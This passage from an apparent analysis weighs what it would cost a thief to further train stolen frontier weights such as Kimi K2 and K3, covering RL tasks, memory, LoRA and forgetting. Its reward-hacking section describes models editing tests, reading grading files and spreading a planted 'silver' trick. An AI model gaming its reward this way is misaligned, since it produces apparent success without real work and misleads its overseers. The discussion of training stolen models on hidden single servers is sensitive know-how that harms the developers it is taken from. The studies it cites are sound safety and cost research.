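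The model learns nothing from the groups in the first and last rows, but the chips still have to generate all 16 attempts in each group. One training step used 480 chips for about 1,500 seconds, which is 200 GPU-hours or $400. The step covered 4,096 attempts, so each attempt cost about 10 cents and each group of 16 cost about $1.56.

If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

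1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 attempts is useful, meaning it includes both a success and a failure, is almost 1 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.98 the chance is 0.28, so a useful group costs nearly $6, and at p = 0.999 it costs nearly $100. A set of tasks that is cheap for training a weak model can therefore become very expensive for training a strong one. Senghaas and colleagues permanently removed a task once all 16 attempts had succeeded.

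Buyers of training tasks apply similar limits. Barber and Denain's 2026 article for the research institute Epoch AI draws on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments. Several wanted a model to solve a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. A task the model never solves may become useful later in training, but it may also be impossible, so one founder wanted a second person to solve such tasks without seeing the answer.

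### What goes into a coding environment

A typical coding environment starts as the version of a GitHub project from just before a programmer fixed a bug. The builder installs everything the project needs and saves the result as an image, a file from which a computer can start identical copies. The model receives a description of the bug and works on one copy inside a sandbox, isolated from the machine that runs it. Afterwards, the verifier runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check that the bug is gone, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

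Many published environments fail basic checks. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, from July 2026, describes how the company tested several public collections by running each task's tests on the untouched code, where they should fail, and again with the original programmer's fix applied, where they should pass. The company repeated failed runs up to ten times to find tests that gave inconsistent results. It kept 4,522 of the 4,578 tasks in R2E-Gym, a collection built from real code changes, and 2,232 of the 4,703 in Multi-SWE, which covers seven programming languages. It kept 6,275 of the 32,079 in SWE-rebench V2, partly because it dropped whole languages whose images were broken.

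A verifier can pass these checks and still reject correct repairs. The hidden tests come from the original fix and may check for details that the description never mentions, such as the exact wording of an error message. The original fix passes, but an equally correct repair that differs in those details fails, and RL then trains the model to avoid such repairs.

Running the sandboxes is a separate engineering problem. INTELLECT-3's programming tasks needed more than 4,000 sandboxes at once. At that scale, the standard management software took up to 2.5 seconds to deliver a command that should have run in milliseconds, so Senghaas and colleagues wrote a faster way to bypass it. A thief could use Prime Intellect's free training software, but would need to set up private sandboxes or risk exposing the stolen model's work to a hosting company.

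### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is scoring well without doing the task. A model repairing a program might edit the tests, or find the fix in a later version of the code left in the project's history. RL strengthens such a trick as it would any other success. R2E-Gym and Multi-SWE had left grading files where a model could read them, and Prime Intellect now adds those files only after an attempt ends. The company doesn't consider this a guarantee against reward hacking, because its verifier runs in the same sandbox the model used.

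In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers planted a hack to see what makes one spread. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts under rules such as "use no commas", with the reward

(1 − w) × V + w × H

where V is the score for following the rules and H is 1 if the text contains the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. Let w be 0.2, a value chosen here for illustration. If two texts both score 0 on the rules and one contains "silver", the rewards are 0.2 and 0, so the training can reward only the hack. If a text without the word scores 0.9 on the rules and a text with it scores 0.5, the rewards are 0.72 and 0.60, so the training favours the better text.

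The results fit this explanation. When a text had to pass every rule to score at all, the model almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half its texts after 38 steps. With only the easiest rule, which the model always followed, the word took 47 steps to appear in half the texts. With seven rules and partial credit, it took 77. Even a rare behaviour could spread when rewarded, as "Tuesday" went from appearing in 0.16% of the model's stories about an ancient forest before training to almost half of them after 100 steps.

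These were tiny models with a reward designed to be hacked, and in other experiments hacking spread less readily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce hacking with RL. They suspect the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to carry a trick from one problem to others, whereas OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models carried tricks over much more readily after supervised fine-tuning.

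The risk of hacking would depend partly on the stolen model's existing tendencies, but a more capable model can also find more obscure exploits, as Composer 2.5 did when it decompiled Java code. Pan and colleagues describe how Cognition hardened its tasks against hacking before using them. Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees treated resistance to hacking as a basic requirement, and one founder said achieving it took many rounds of revision.

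### What laboratories pay

Commercial tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, though software tasks occasionally reach $20,000. The environment a task runs in can cost more. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a working copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to train its agents. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much.

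The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is still small compared with what the largest laboratories spend on computing. Barber and Denain compare it with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

For a smaller trainer, buying the tasks could easily cost more than the computing needed to train on them. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* describes a project with Nvidia that used 2,500 checked tasks in office software to train one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. About 11 hours of training on 128 GB200 chips raised the model's score on a public test of such work from 34.0% to 57.7%. At $4 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $5,600. Buying 2,500 tasks at the prices above would cost between $500,000 and $5 million.

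The ratio is very different at a frontier laboratory, where models are larger and attempts longer. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL. Mechanize has a reason to estimate high, because that makes its product look cheap by comparison, but if the cost is of that order, training on bad tasks would be wasteful.

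A thief with money could probably buy some of the training tasks and verifiers that the laboratories buy. The sellers include specialist start-ups and data companies such as Mercor, Turing and Surge. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises ready-made tasks in complete software projects and Linux terminals, with hidden verifiers for the terminal tasks. Sellers don't need access to the model and, according to Barber and Denain, often don't know how customers use their products.

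High-quality tasks are harder to buy in large numbers. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was not. A laboratory researcher complained that many copied websites were too buggy to be useful. When Prime Intellect launched its public hub for environments, it argued that the infrastructure and cost of training and running models had replaced access to them as the biggest barrier. The company sells that infrastructure, but its account and the complaints about quality can both be right. A small team may run out of engineers and chips before it runs out of public tasks, while a large laboratory can use up good tasks faster than people can make them.

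### Free tasks

The public supply of training tasks has grown quickly. By July 2026, Prime Intellect's collection contained about 198,000 software tasks, 28,600 terminal tasks and 137,600 web-search tasks, though not all of them had been fully checked. Another public catalogue, Hugging Face's *Environments*, includes a set of 10,000 tool-use tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments.

*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026) explains why people cannot write enough of these tasks by hand. A benchmark may have a few hundred tasks at most, which is enough to test a model but far too few to train one, so builders automate the process. SWE-smith, the largest software collection in Prime Intellect's catalogue with more than 80,000 tasks, starts with projects whose tests all pass. A program inserts a bug that makes some tests fail, and a language model writes a description of the problem. The original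 code provides a correct fix. R2E-Gym takes real code changes from a project's history and has a model write the missing descriptions.

Training on free tasks can be inexpensive. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow on five public datasets, including logic puzzles used for INTELLECT-3. Training the chosen version took about 36 hours on 64 H100 chips, or $4,600 at $2 per chip-hour, not counting trials of different data mixtures. The model improved on tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, and wrote 30% to 50% less text. However, it had not been through RL before, whereas a stolen model almost certainly would have been.

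### SERA: training a coding agent without tests

If the trainer has a capable teacher, even the tests may be unnecessary. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent with supervised fine-tuning alone. Ai2's small team had 32 GPUs and chose this method because RL needed too much infrastructure. It generated examples in four steps:

- The software picks a random function in a project and tells the teacher, vaguely, that it has a certain type of bug. The teacher explores the code and makes a change.
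- The teacher writes a description of that change, in the style of a programmer's request.
- The teacher starts again with only the description and tries to reproduce the change.
- The software calculates what share of the lines in the first change also appear in the second. If the first has 10 lines and the second reproduces 6 of them, the score is 0.6.

The team can use this score to select examples, but found that stricter checking made little difference at the scales it tested. A model can apparently learn to navigate a project and turn a request into code even from an example whose final code change is imperfect.

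The agent solved 49.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub repairs, when limited to 32,000 tokens, and 54.2% when limited to 64,000. Generating the data and training an agent that beat earlier fully open ones took 40 GPU-days and cost $2,000. Shen and colleagues estimate that matching this performance would cost 26 times as much with an earlier RL method and 57 times as much with SWE-smith's data. These multiples come from curves fitted to their results and depend on the systems they chose for comparison.

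Shen and colleagues also specialised a model in a single project for $1,300. After training on 8,000 examples from the web framework Django, it matched its teacher on Django tasks, while training on twice as many examples from other projects did not achieve this. A thief could use the same method to fit a smaller model to one private codebase, with the stolen model as teacher. The method might also improve the stolen model itself, because the student learned details of the project that the teacher had to look up each time. However, the main results are for a student weaker than its teacher. Shen and colleagues expect that improving a model with no stronger teacher may require RL, and therefore verifiers. Their line-matching score would be a poor verifier because it would penalise a correct repair that used different code.

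### Tasks written by the model itself

A stolen frontier model could do much of the work of building environments. In Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), more than 1,000 copies of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 worked in parallel for several days with almost no supervision. They wrote 4,504 tasks in 1,040 settings, such as booking treatments at a spa. Each task has a small database, tools for changing it, a request, a reference solution and a verifier. The software accepted a task only if the verifier rejected the starting database and accepted the database after the reference solution was run. It then had GPT-5-mini attempt the task 20 times to check that it was as hard as intended.

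Training on the tasks did improve weaker models. During RL, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average reward rose from 30% to about 70%, although this was measured on the tasks it was trained on. In a separate experiment, a Nemotron base model was trained to imitate GLM-5.1's attempts, and its score on a public test of tool use rose from 18.9% to 52.3%. Nvidia's finished version of the model scored 73.5%.

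GLM-5.1 had little left to learn from these tasks, because it solved those at the hardest level 79% of the time on average, and at least half of them about 98% of the time or more. Prime Intellect plans to make harder tasks by starting from that level and testing them on a stronger model. A thief could do the same with the stolen model and keep only the tasks it solves sometimes but not always.

That filter also keeps tasks with faulty verifiers, because they look hard too. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 tasks, 50 of which have verifiers that often reject correct work. If a weak model struggles with half of the 950 sound tasks, the filter keeps 475 sound tasks and 50 faulty ones. If a strong model struggles with only 2% of them, the filter keeps 19 sound tasks and 50 faulty ones, so most of the training tasks would be faulty. The faulty share will tend to rise as the model improves,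 unless the model also gets better at writing verifiers.

It can be hard to tell the difference, as in one spa task where the customer wants a gentle massage with "nothing too hard on the pressure". GLM-5.1 failed a third of the time, nearly always because it chose a massage that is known for gentle movements but was listed in the database as medium pressure. Prime Intellect treats this as the model's error because it relied on general knowledge instead of the database, but a customer might have been happy with the booking. A single model had written both the request and the verifier, so checking that its reference solution passed could not show which reading was right.

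Software avoids part of this problem because a model can create a task without being able to solve it. It can subtly break a working program or, as in Cursor's synthetic tasks, remove a feature. The tests that passed before can then check the solution, so the model doesn't have to judge its own answer. The holder of a stolen model could probably make a very large number of these tasks, paying only for computing, and pay people mainly to inspect the ones the model keeps failing. In fields where a program can't check the result, such as legal advice or the design of a laboratory experiment, the thief would still need experts to judge which attempts were good.

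## Fitting Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 into memory for training

Someone with good training tasks still needs enough chips to hold the model in memory while it trains. For a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model such as Kimi K2, memory can be a bigger obstacle than computation, because all the experts have to be loaded even though each token uses only a few.

### What takes up the memory

Ordinary training stores several numbers for every weight. One is the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss. Adam, the most common training algorithm, also keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each step. Trainers usually also keep a more precise master copy of the weights. Together, the averages and the master copy are called the optimiser state.

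The master copy is necessary because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to record small changes. In the usual 16-bit format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in jumps of about 0.0001. If each training step moves it by 0.000001, rounding cancels every step. A 32-bit master copy adds up the small changes until they are large enough to change the 16-bit weight.

| Stored for each weight | Bytes | Kimi K2 (1.04 trillion) | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) |
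|---|---|---|---|
| The weight, at 16 bits | 2 | 2.1 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Its gradient, at 16 bits | 2 | 2.1 TB | 5.6 TB |
| Master copy, at 32 bits | 4 | 4.2 TB | 11.2 TB |
| Adam's two averages, at 32 bits | 8 | 8.3 TB | 22.4 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16.6 TB | 44.8 TB |

K2 would fill 208 chips of 80 GB each, and K3 would fill 560.

Training can use less than 16 bytes per parameter. The Muon algorithm, described in Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* (2025), keeps one running average per parameter instead of two, which would reduce the total for K2 to about 12.5 TB. Moonshot also recommends Muon for fine-tuning K2, because models pretrained with Muon respond best to it. A thief might not know which algorithm a stolen model was pretrained with.

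Developers can also save chip memory by keeping the optimiser state in a server's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper. Engineers at the training company Applied Compute did this with K3 (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026, *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*). Their set-up at first needed 12 bytes of ordinary memory per weight, including 4 for a copy of the gradients. Adam updates each weight independently, so they sent the gradients over in small pieces and updated the weights as each piece arrived, which removed nearly all of those 4 bytes.

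Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of each layer, because it uses them to calculate the gradients. They take up more memory as a chip processes more text. K3 sends each token to 16 experts in a layer, and each expert produces lists of 3,072 numbers. With 100,000 tokens on one chip, a single 32-bit set of these lists takes up

100,000 × 16 × 3,072 × 4 bytes ≈ 20 GB

For one operation, the standard software saved six such sets, or nearly 120 GB on a chip with about 270 GB of memory. Feng and Bertoncini rewrote the operation to save only its input and recalculate the rest when needed, which freed about 90 GB per chip. This and the piecemeal updates reduced the number of chips needed to train one copy of the model by about 40%.

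A full K3 checkpoint, including the optimiser state needed to resume training, is about 28 TB. Writing it to shared storage at 5 or 6 GB a second takes over an hour, although Feng and Bertoncini made writing two to four times faster by bypassing the operating system's cache.

### Why small jobs still need many chips

The arithmetic is modest by comparison. Training K2 on a billion tokens takes about

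6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

At the chip speed assumed for Composer 2, this is about 130 H100-hours, or roughly $270 at $2 an hour. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would need about 430 H100-hours, or $870. A billion tokens is also a large dataset for a specialised job, since the thousand solutions used for s1 came to a few million tokens.

If the model fit on one chip, the trainer could rent one and wait 130 hours. K2 needs at least 208 chips to fit in memory, and they would finish the arithmetic in about 40 minutes. For a small job, memory therefore sets the minimum cluster size. A run like Cursor's, at an estimated 12 million H100-hours, would require thousands of chips anyway.

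Spreading the model across many chips also means moving a lot of data between them. K2 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, which travels to eight experts and back in each of 60 layers. At two bytes per number, that can be 14 MB of data for a single token before the gradient calculation begins. Moonshot trained K2 on machines with fast links between them and timed the transfers to happen while the chips were computing. Chips with slow connections could spend most of the same training run waiting for data.

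### A second copy for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) also needs a second copy of the model, because the program that generates attempts and the one that trains on them split the weights across chips differently. The generating program needs extra memory to store results from earlier tokens.

*Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimum of 288 A100 chips with 80 GB each for full RL on Kimi K2 Thinking, using sequences of about 4,000 tokens and no ordinary memory. The model trains on 256 chips and generates attempts on the other 32. The 256 training chips hold 20.5 TB, enough for the 16.6 TB calculated above plus about 4 TB of activations. At $2 per chip-hour, all 288 would cost about $14,000 a day. If the trainer also penalises drift from the starting model, full training needs a third copy of the model to supply the starting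 probabilities.

The generating copy can be compressed. With four-bit weights, K3 fits on one of Feng and Bertoncini's B300 machines and runs well on two, compared with four for a 16-bit copy. The compressed copy's token probabilities differed from the training copy's by about as much as a 16-bit copy's did. Feng and Bertoncini suspect that K3 tolerates compression unusually well because fewer than half of the parameters it uses for each token are stored at low precision, versus about 97% for GLM-5.2.

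### How much LoRA saves

LoRA freezes the model's original weights, so they need no gradients or optimiser state. At four bits each, K2's weights take up about 0.5 TB and would fit on 7 chips of 80 GB, while K3's take up about 1.4 TB and would fit on 18. The actual files are somewhat larger because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. A guide to *Kimi K2.5* from the software company Unsloth gives the full model's size as 630 GB.

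The added matrices can take up a lot of memory in a model with hundreds of experts per layer. Jiang puts them at 32 billion parameters for K2 at rank 32. At 16 bytes per parameter, they would need another 0.5 TB, as much as the frozen weights. Trainers therefore let experts share some of the matrices.

LoRA also makes RL simpler. After each step, the software can send only the small matrices to the generating copy. It can also switch them off to recover the starting model's probabilities, so it needs no third copy. Generation is slower if the matrices stay separate from the weights, but merging them means transferring every weight and losing some precision to rounding.

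LoRA is especially useful for a model such as K3, which Moonshot distributes with four-bit weights, because those compressed weights can stay as they are. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained the model to work at that precision from supervised fine-tuning onwards. Someone who trained every weight would have to expand the file to 16 bits and later compress it again without losing the improvement.

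### LoRA-based RL on Kimi K2 and Kimi K3

Mind Lab, which makes the Macaron models and employs Jiang, trained Kimi K2 this way in December 2025. KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1* reports that the company used 64 H800 chips and came close to the results of full training with about 10% of the resources. Sixty-four chips is 22% of Jiang's 288-chip minimum for full training, so the 10% figure is probably relative to a larger cluster. The memory figures are plausible, since 64 chips of 80 GB hold 5.1 TB, enough for two 16-bit copies of K2 and the LoRA matrices.

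LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a LoRA run on 64 GB300 chips that began from the published four-bit weights. The training program used a 16-bit copy of the weights and took up about 155 GiB per chip. The generating program, with its four-bit copy and working memory, took up about 225 GiB. Each chip has only 277 GiB, so the programs took turns, with each freeing most of its memory while the other worked.

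In 12 hours the model completed 60 training steps on mathematics problems, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 13 of the 30 problems to 23. Most of the gain probably came from learning to write shorter answers, because the test cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. With a higher token limit, even the 3-billion-parameter VibeThinker solves over 90% of such problems. The run still shows that free software can carry out RL on a model of this size.

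It also shows how far memory and communication can outweigh arithmetic. Each step used 64 attempts of at most 4,096 tokens, so the whole run covered no more than 16 million tokens. Generating a token and training on it with LoRA takes about six operations per active parameter, which gives

6 × 104 billion × 16 million ≈ 10¹⁹ operations

One H100 could do that in about 7 hours at the assumed speed. The run took 768 chip-hours on newer GB300 chips, more than 100 times as long. At $4 per chip-hour, that would cost about $3,100. Testing and start-up account for some of the difference, but such small batches also leave very large clusters mostly idle. More attempts per step would use the chips better, up to a point.

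The engineering is still hard to get right. Feng and Bertoncini's full RL on K3 went wrong because the generating program multiplied two sets of weights together when it loaded the model, then kept using the result after RL had changed the weights. The program generated faulty attempts without reporting an error. Jiang describes a bug in the system that records which experts processed each token. The generating program numbered every layer, while the training program numbered only those with experts, so training used the wrong experts. A thief would have to find such faults without help from the model's developer or other users.

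### Training on a single server

For supervised fine-tuning, it is even cheaper to keep the experts in ordinary memory. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes how two free programs do this together. LLaMA-Factory prepares the data and runs the training loop. KTransformers puts the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, on the graphics chips and has the server's main processor do most of the experts' arithmetic. This works because the attention layers hold a small share of the weights, while the experts hold most of them but use only a few for each token.

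The developers fine-tuned DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with LoRA on a server with two RTX 4090 graphics cards. Training used about 70 GB of graphics memory and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of ordinary memory. Holding the entire model in graphics memory would have taken about 1.4 TB. On a similar server with about 2 TB of ordinary memory, the software can train Kimi K2.5 at nearly the same speed.

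At that speed, about 40 tokens a second, one pass through a thousand solutions of 3,600 tokens would take 25 hours, and a billion tokens would take more than nine months. RL would be slower still, because the model would also have to generate its attempts. The method suits a narrow job with a few thousand examples, and a single server is much easier to hide than a cluster.

KVCache-AI trained DeepSeek V3 on medical questions from Africa, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 58% to 79%. The smaller DeepSeek V2 Lite rose from 6% to 48%, but before training it had probably been failing to answer in the expected format, and some of V3's gain may have the same cause. KVCache-AI used at most 20,000 examples in most of its tests. It presents the results as evidence that the system works and makes no general claims about how well the method teaches medicine.

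An update in April 2026 rebuilt the software. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers v0.6.1* reports that the new version halved the use of ordinary memory and trained 6 to 12 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload, a common way to move training data off the graphics chips. The speedup wasn't measured against the earlier version, so it doesn't mean that DeepSeek V3 now trains at 240 tokens a second or more.

### What LoRA gives up

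The most thorough comparison of LoRA with full training is Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, including a 30-billion-parameter MoE model, at ranks from 1 to 512. They searched for the best learning rate in each case, because LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full training and using the same rate for both would make the comparison unfair.

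On small and medium-sized sets of examples, LoRA learned as much from each example as full training. With more data it fell behind, sooner at low ranks, because its small matrices had reached their capacity. Using a large batch of examples at each step also hurt LoRA's performance more than full training's. That could be a drawback on a big cluster, which needs large batches to use its chips fully.

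The researchers estimate that a network can store about two bits per parameter, and that memorising ordinary text takes about one bit per token. These figures suggest that K2's 32 billion added parameters could memorise about 64 billion tokens. Learning general patterns may take less capacity than memorising, but a few trillion tokens of continued pretraining, as in Cognition's work on Inkling-Small, would be far beyond this limit.

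In RL, by contrast, LoRA matched full training on mathematics problems even at rank 1. The researchers attribute this to how little information RL provides. An attempt graded only as a pass or a fail supplies at most about one bit, regardless of its length. In one experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most about 320,000 bits, while the smallest LoRA matrices for the 8-billion-parameter Llama contained 3 million numbers.

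Later tests partly support these findings. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* found that LoRA matched full training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on small datasets, in both supervised fine-tuning and RL. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) compared more than 12 ways of training a small number of parameters with RL. Several variants of LoRA consistently beat the standard form. The most restricted methods had too little flexibility to learn well, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that rank 1 is always enough.

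Using LoRA repeatedly may also make a model forget earlier abilities. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA left strong new directions in the weight matrices, which full training did not, and that these directions caused forgetting. They can build up over successive rounds of fine-tuning. In a single round, though, LoRA caused less forgetting than full training did.

None of these experiments resembles the months of agent training behind Composer 2, for which Cursor adjusted every weight. The one-bit argument also applies less well to methods that give the model more information per attempt, such as Cursor's hints about individual mistakes. LoRA is probably a good choice for a thief who wants to specialise a stolen model with a few thousand examples or a short RL run. For continued pretraining or a broad attempt to overtake the developer, it might save memory but produce a weaker model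 than training every weight would.

LoRA also saves less arithmetic than memory. Full training does three multiplications of about equal size for each weight matrix. The first produces the layer's output, the second passes the error back to earlier layers, and the third calculates the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA avoids most of the third but still needs the first two, so it does about two-thirds of the work.

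### Rented training services

Customers of a training service can avoid the hardware problem altogether. Thinking Machines Lab offers one, Tinker, which trains models with LoRA. The customer writes the training loop, including the examples and how attempts are scored, and runs it on an ordinary computer. The loop sends instructions to calculate gradients, update the LoRA matrices or generate text, and the company carries them out on its own chips.

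Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* describes a similar service for K3. A run with about 20 RL steps and 860,000 training tokens costs about $65 and takes less than an hour. In one demonstration, K3 learned to combine given numbers into a target, such as 45 − 39 + 14 = 20, and its score rose from about 80% of the maximum to nearly perfect within ten steps. In another, it learned to cross a grid without stepping into holes, at first succeeding about half the time and eventually nearly always. These are toy tasks chosen by a company that sells the service, but they show that someone can try an idea on a 2.8-trillion-parameter model for about $65 when somebody else already has it loaded.

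The price is low because customers share one copy of K3's weights, which Fireworks AI keeps in memory. Fireworks AI adds each customer's small matrices to that copy, so serving another customer costs very little. It also offers full RL on Kimi K2.5 to selected customers, and recommends full training for continued pretraining, learning a new language, or learning many unrelated tasks at once.

A thief could use these services to practise on K3, testing tasks, rewards and training settings before working on the stolen model. To train the stolen model there, the thief would have to upload its weights. The provider could copy them, and its engineers might notice an unfamiliar architecture or ask where a model of that size came from. Training it would also cost much more than training K3, because no other customers would be using the same model. Renting whole machines and running free software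 such as Miles would reveal less, although the owner of the machines would still control the hardware holding the weights.

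## What further training damages, and how it is repaired

A holder who can train a huge model can still make it worse, because training in one area can weaken a model in others. This effect is called catastrophic forgetting. A small experiment in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) shows how much a finished model can lose this way and how much of the loss can be repaired.

### Teaching a model company documents

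The researchers wanted an assistant that knew their company's internal documents, so they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. Alibaba had already trained this model to follow instructions and reason. The researchers then tested the fine-tuned model with questions about the documents and with IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a word limit. Scores are percentages.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
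|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the first score and nearly halved the second. Trainers often reduce forgetting by mixing in some of the model's original training data, but the researchers didn't have Alibaba's, so they used Qwen3-8B's replies to prompts from the public Tülu 3 collection as the chat part of the mixture. This prevented most of the damage, but no mixture kept the score at 85%, even one made entirely of chat. With LoRA, the model learned less about the documents and still became worse at following instructions.

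A model can get worse by imitating its own replies. The researchers suggest that this happens because each batch is a small random sample, so it never exactly matches the model's probabilities. The first batch changes the weights slightly. From then on, the stored replies come from a slightly different model than the one being trained, and the errors build up.

### How on-policy distillation works

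In ordinary distillation, the teacher writes the text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes it and the teacher grades it. The teacher reads the student's reply and calculates the probability that it would have given each token. The advantage for a token is

log p(teacher) − log p(student)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is +0.47. When the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. Because the teacher never changes, it keeps moving the student back toward the same behavior, which stored replies cannot do.

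On-policy distillation takes little compute because the teacher model scores every token, while ordinary RL often gives one score to a whole attempt. Thinking Machines cites Alibaba's own comparison for a Qwen3 model, in which RL took 17,920 GPU-hours to reach 67.6% on AIME 2024 and on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours to reach 74.4%.

To repair the company assistant, the researchers used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, with Tülu 3 prompts unrelated to the documents. The assistant recovered most of its ability to follow instructions. Its score on the documents also rose, perhaps because following instructions better helps a model answer questions. A thief can likewise use the original stolen model as the teacher to restore skills lost in further training, but has no stronger teacher to help surpass that model.

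### Why reinforcement learning usually forgets less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on mathematics, chemistry or tool use. It used supervised fine-tuning for some and RL for others, varied the settings, and tested the results on six unrelated benchmarks. The RL versions improved at the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. The fine-tuned versions lost other abilities as they improved, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

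Their explanation is that RL finds a solution close to what the model already does. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem by method A in 60% of attempts, by method B in 10%, and fails in the remaining 30%. RL can reach a perfect score by removing the failures, which leaves A at 86% and B at 14%. Fine-tuning on an expert's solutions that all use method B would also give a perfect score, but with B at 100%. A standard measure of the distance between the old probabilities p and the new ones q is the KL divergence,

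Σ q log(q / p)

The shift from the original model is log(1/0.7) = 0.36 for the RL solution and log(1/0.1) = 2.30 for the expert's, so the second model has moved much further for the same score.

In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, a version of this distance that swaps p and q explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71%. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less accurately.

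Shenfeld and colleagues also tested which part of RL limits forgetting. Training only on the model's own correct attempts caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, so making failed attempts less likely is not essential. In the toy experiment, supervised fine-tuning on textbook answers caused even less forgetting than RL when the answers were chosen to be as close as possible to what the original model would produce. The source of the examples therefore seems to matter more than the training algorithm.

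Shenfeld and colleagues do not know whether the rule holds at frontier scale, and it has failed in some tests at smaller scale. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares the same kind of distance with losses in instruction following. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation was +0.51 on one set of training data and −0.55 on another. A thief could use the distance as a rough warning but would still need to test the model.

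The same paper found that fine-tuning consistently damaged instruction following, mathematics and code, the three areas that the developers' post-training had improved in all four models tested. Training Qwen3-8B on unrelated data raised its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 47% to 54%, but its base model had also been better at those tasks than the finished model. Fine-tuning seems to move a model back towards its pretrained state, so careless training could undo the developer's post-training.

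### Whether long pretraining makes a model fragile

Frontier developers pretrain on many trillions of tokens, which may make their models easier to damage through further training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared copies of OLMo-1B, Ai2's one-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy scored 2% to 3% lower on several tests than the 2.3-trillion-token copy.

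To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its text predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Lower learning rates reduced the damage but can leave the model with less of the new skill.

It is hard to say whether this applies to a frontier model. Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. In OLMo-1B, the effect began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Kimi K2.5 was trained on roughly 30 trillion tokens, which is about 940 per active parameter but only 29 per total parameter. Nobody has established which ratio matters for an MoE model, or whether either does. Cursor's large gains from further training Kimi K2.5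 suggest that any added fragility was manageable, at least in programming.

### Losses that ordinary tests miss

Cursor published no results for Composer 2 outside programming, so outsiders cannot tell what Kimi K2.5 lost. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in seven finished assistants with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each on 60,000 examples, half of them legal or medical, and compared it with the original on 28 benchmarks.

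The largest model, Qwen3 Next 80B, uses a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. After legal-domain training, its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. Its scores for general knowledge and instruction following rose by less than 1%, so a check of only those two would have missed the damage.

The damage varied by model family. Supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture reduced instruction following by 13.5% in Llama models but only 2.1% in Qwen models. Llama models also lost 7.2% in tool use and 16.6% in keeping track of a conversation over several turns. Gemma models became much more likely to refuse requests that left out some information. Long-context skills mostly survived, and larger models were not consistently safer. In a controlled comparison, direct preference optimisation (DPO) caused an average loss of 2.7%, compared with 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning.

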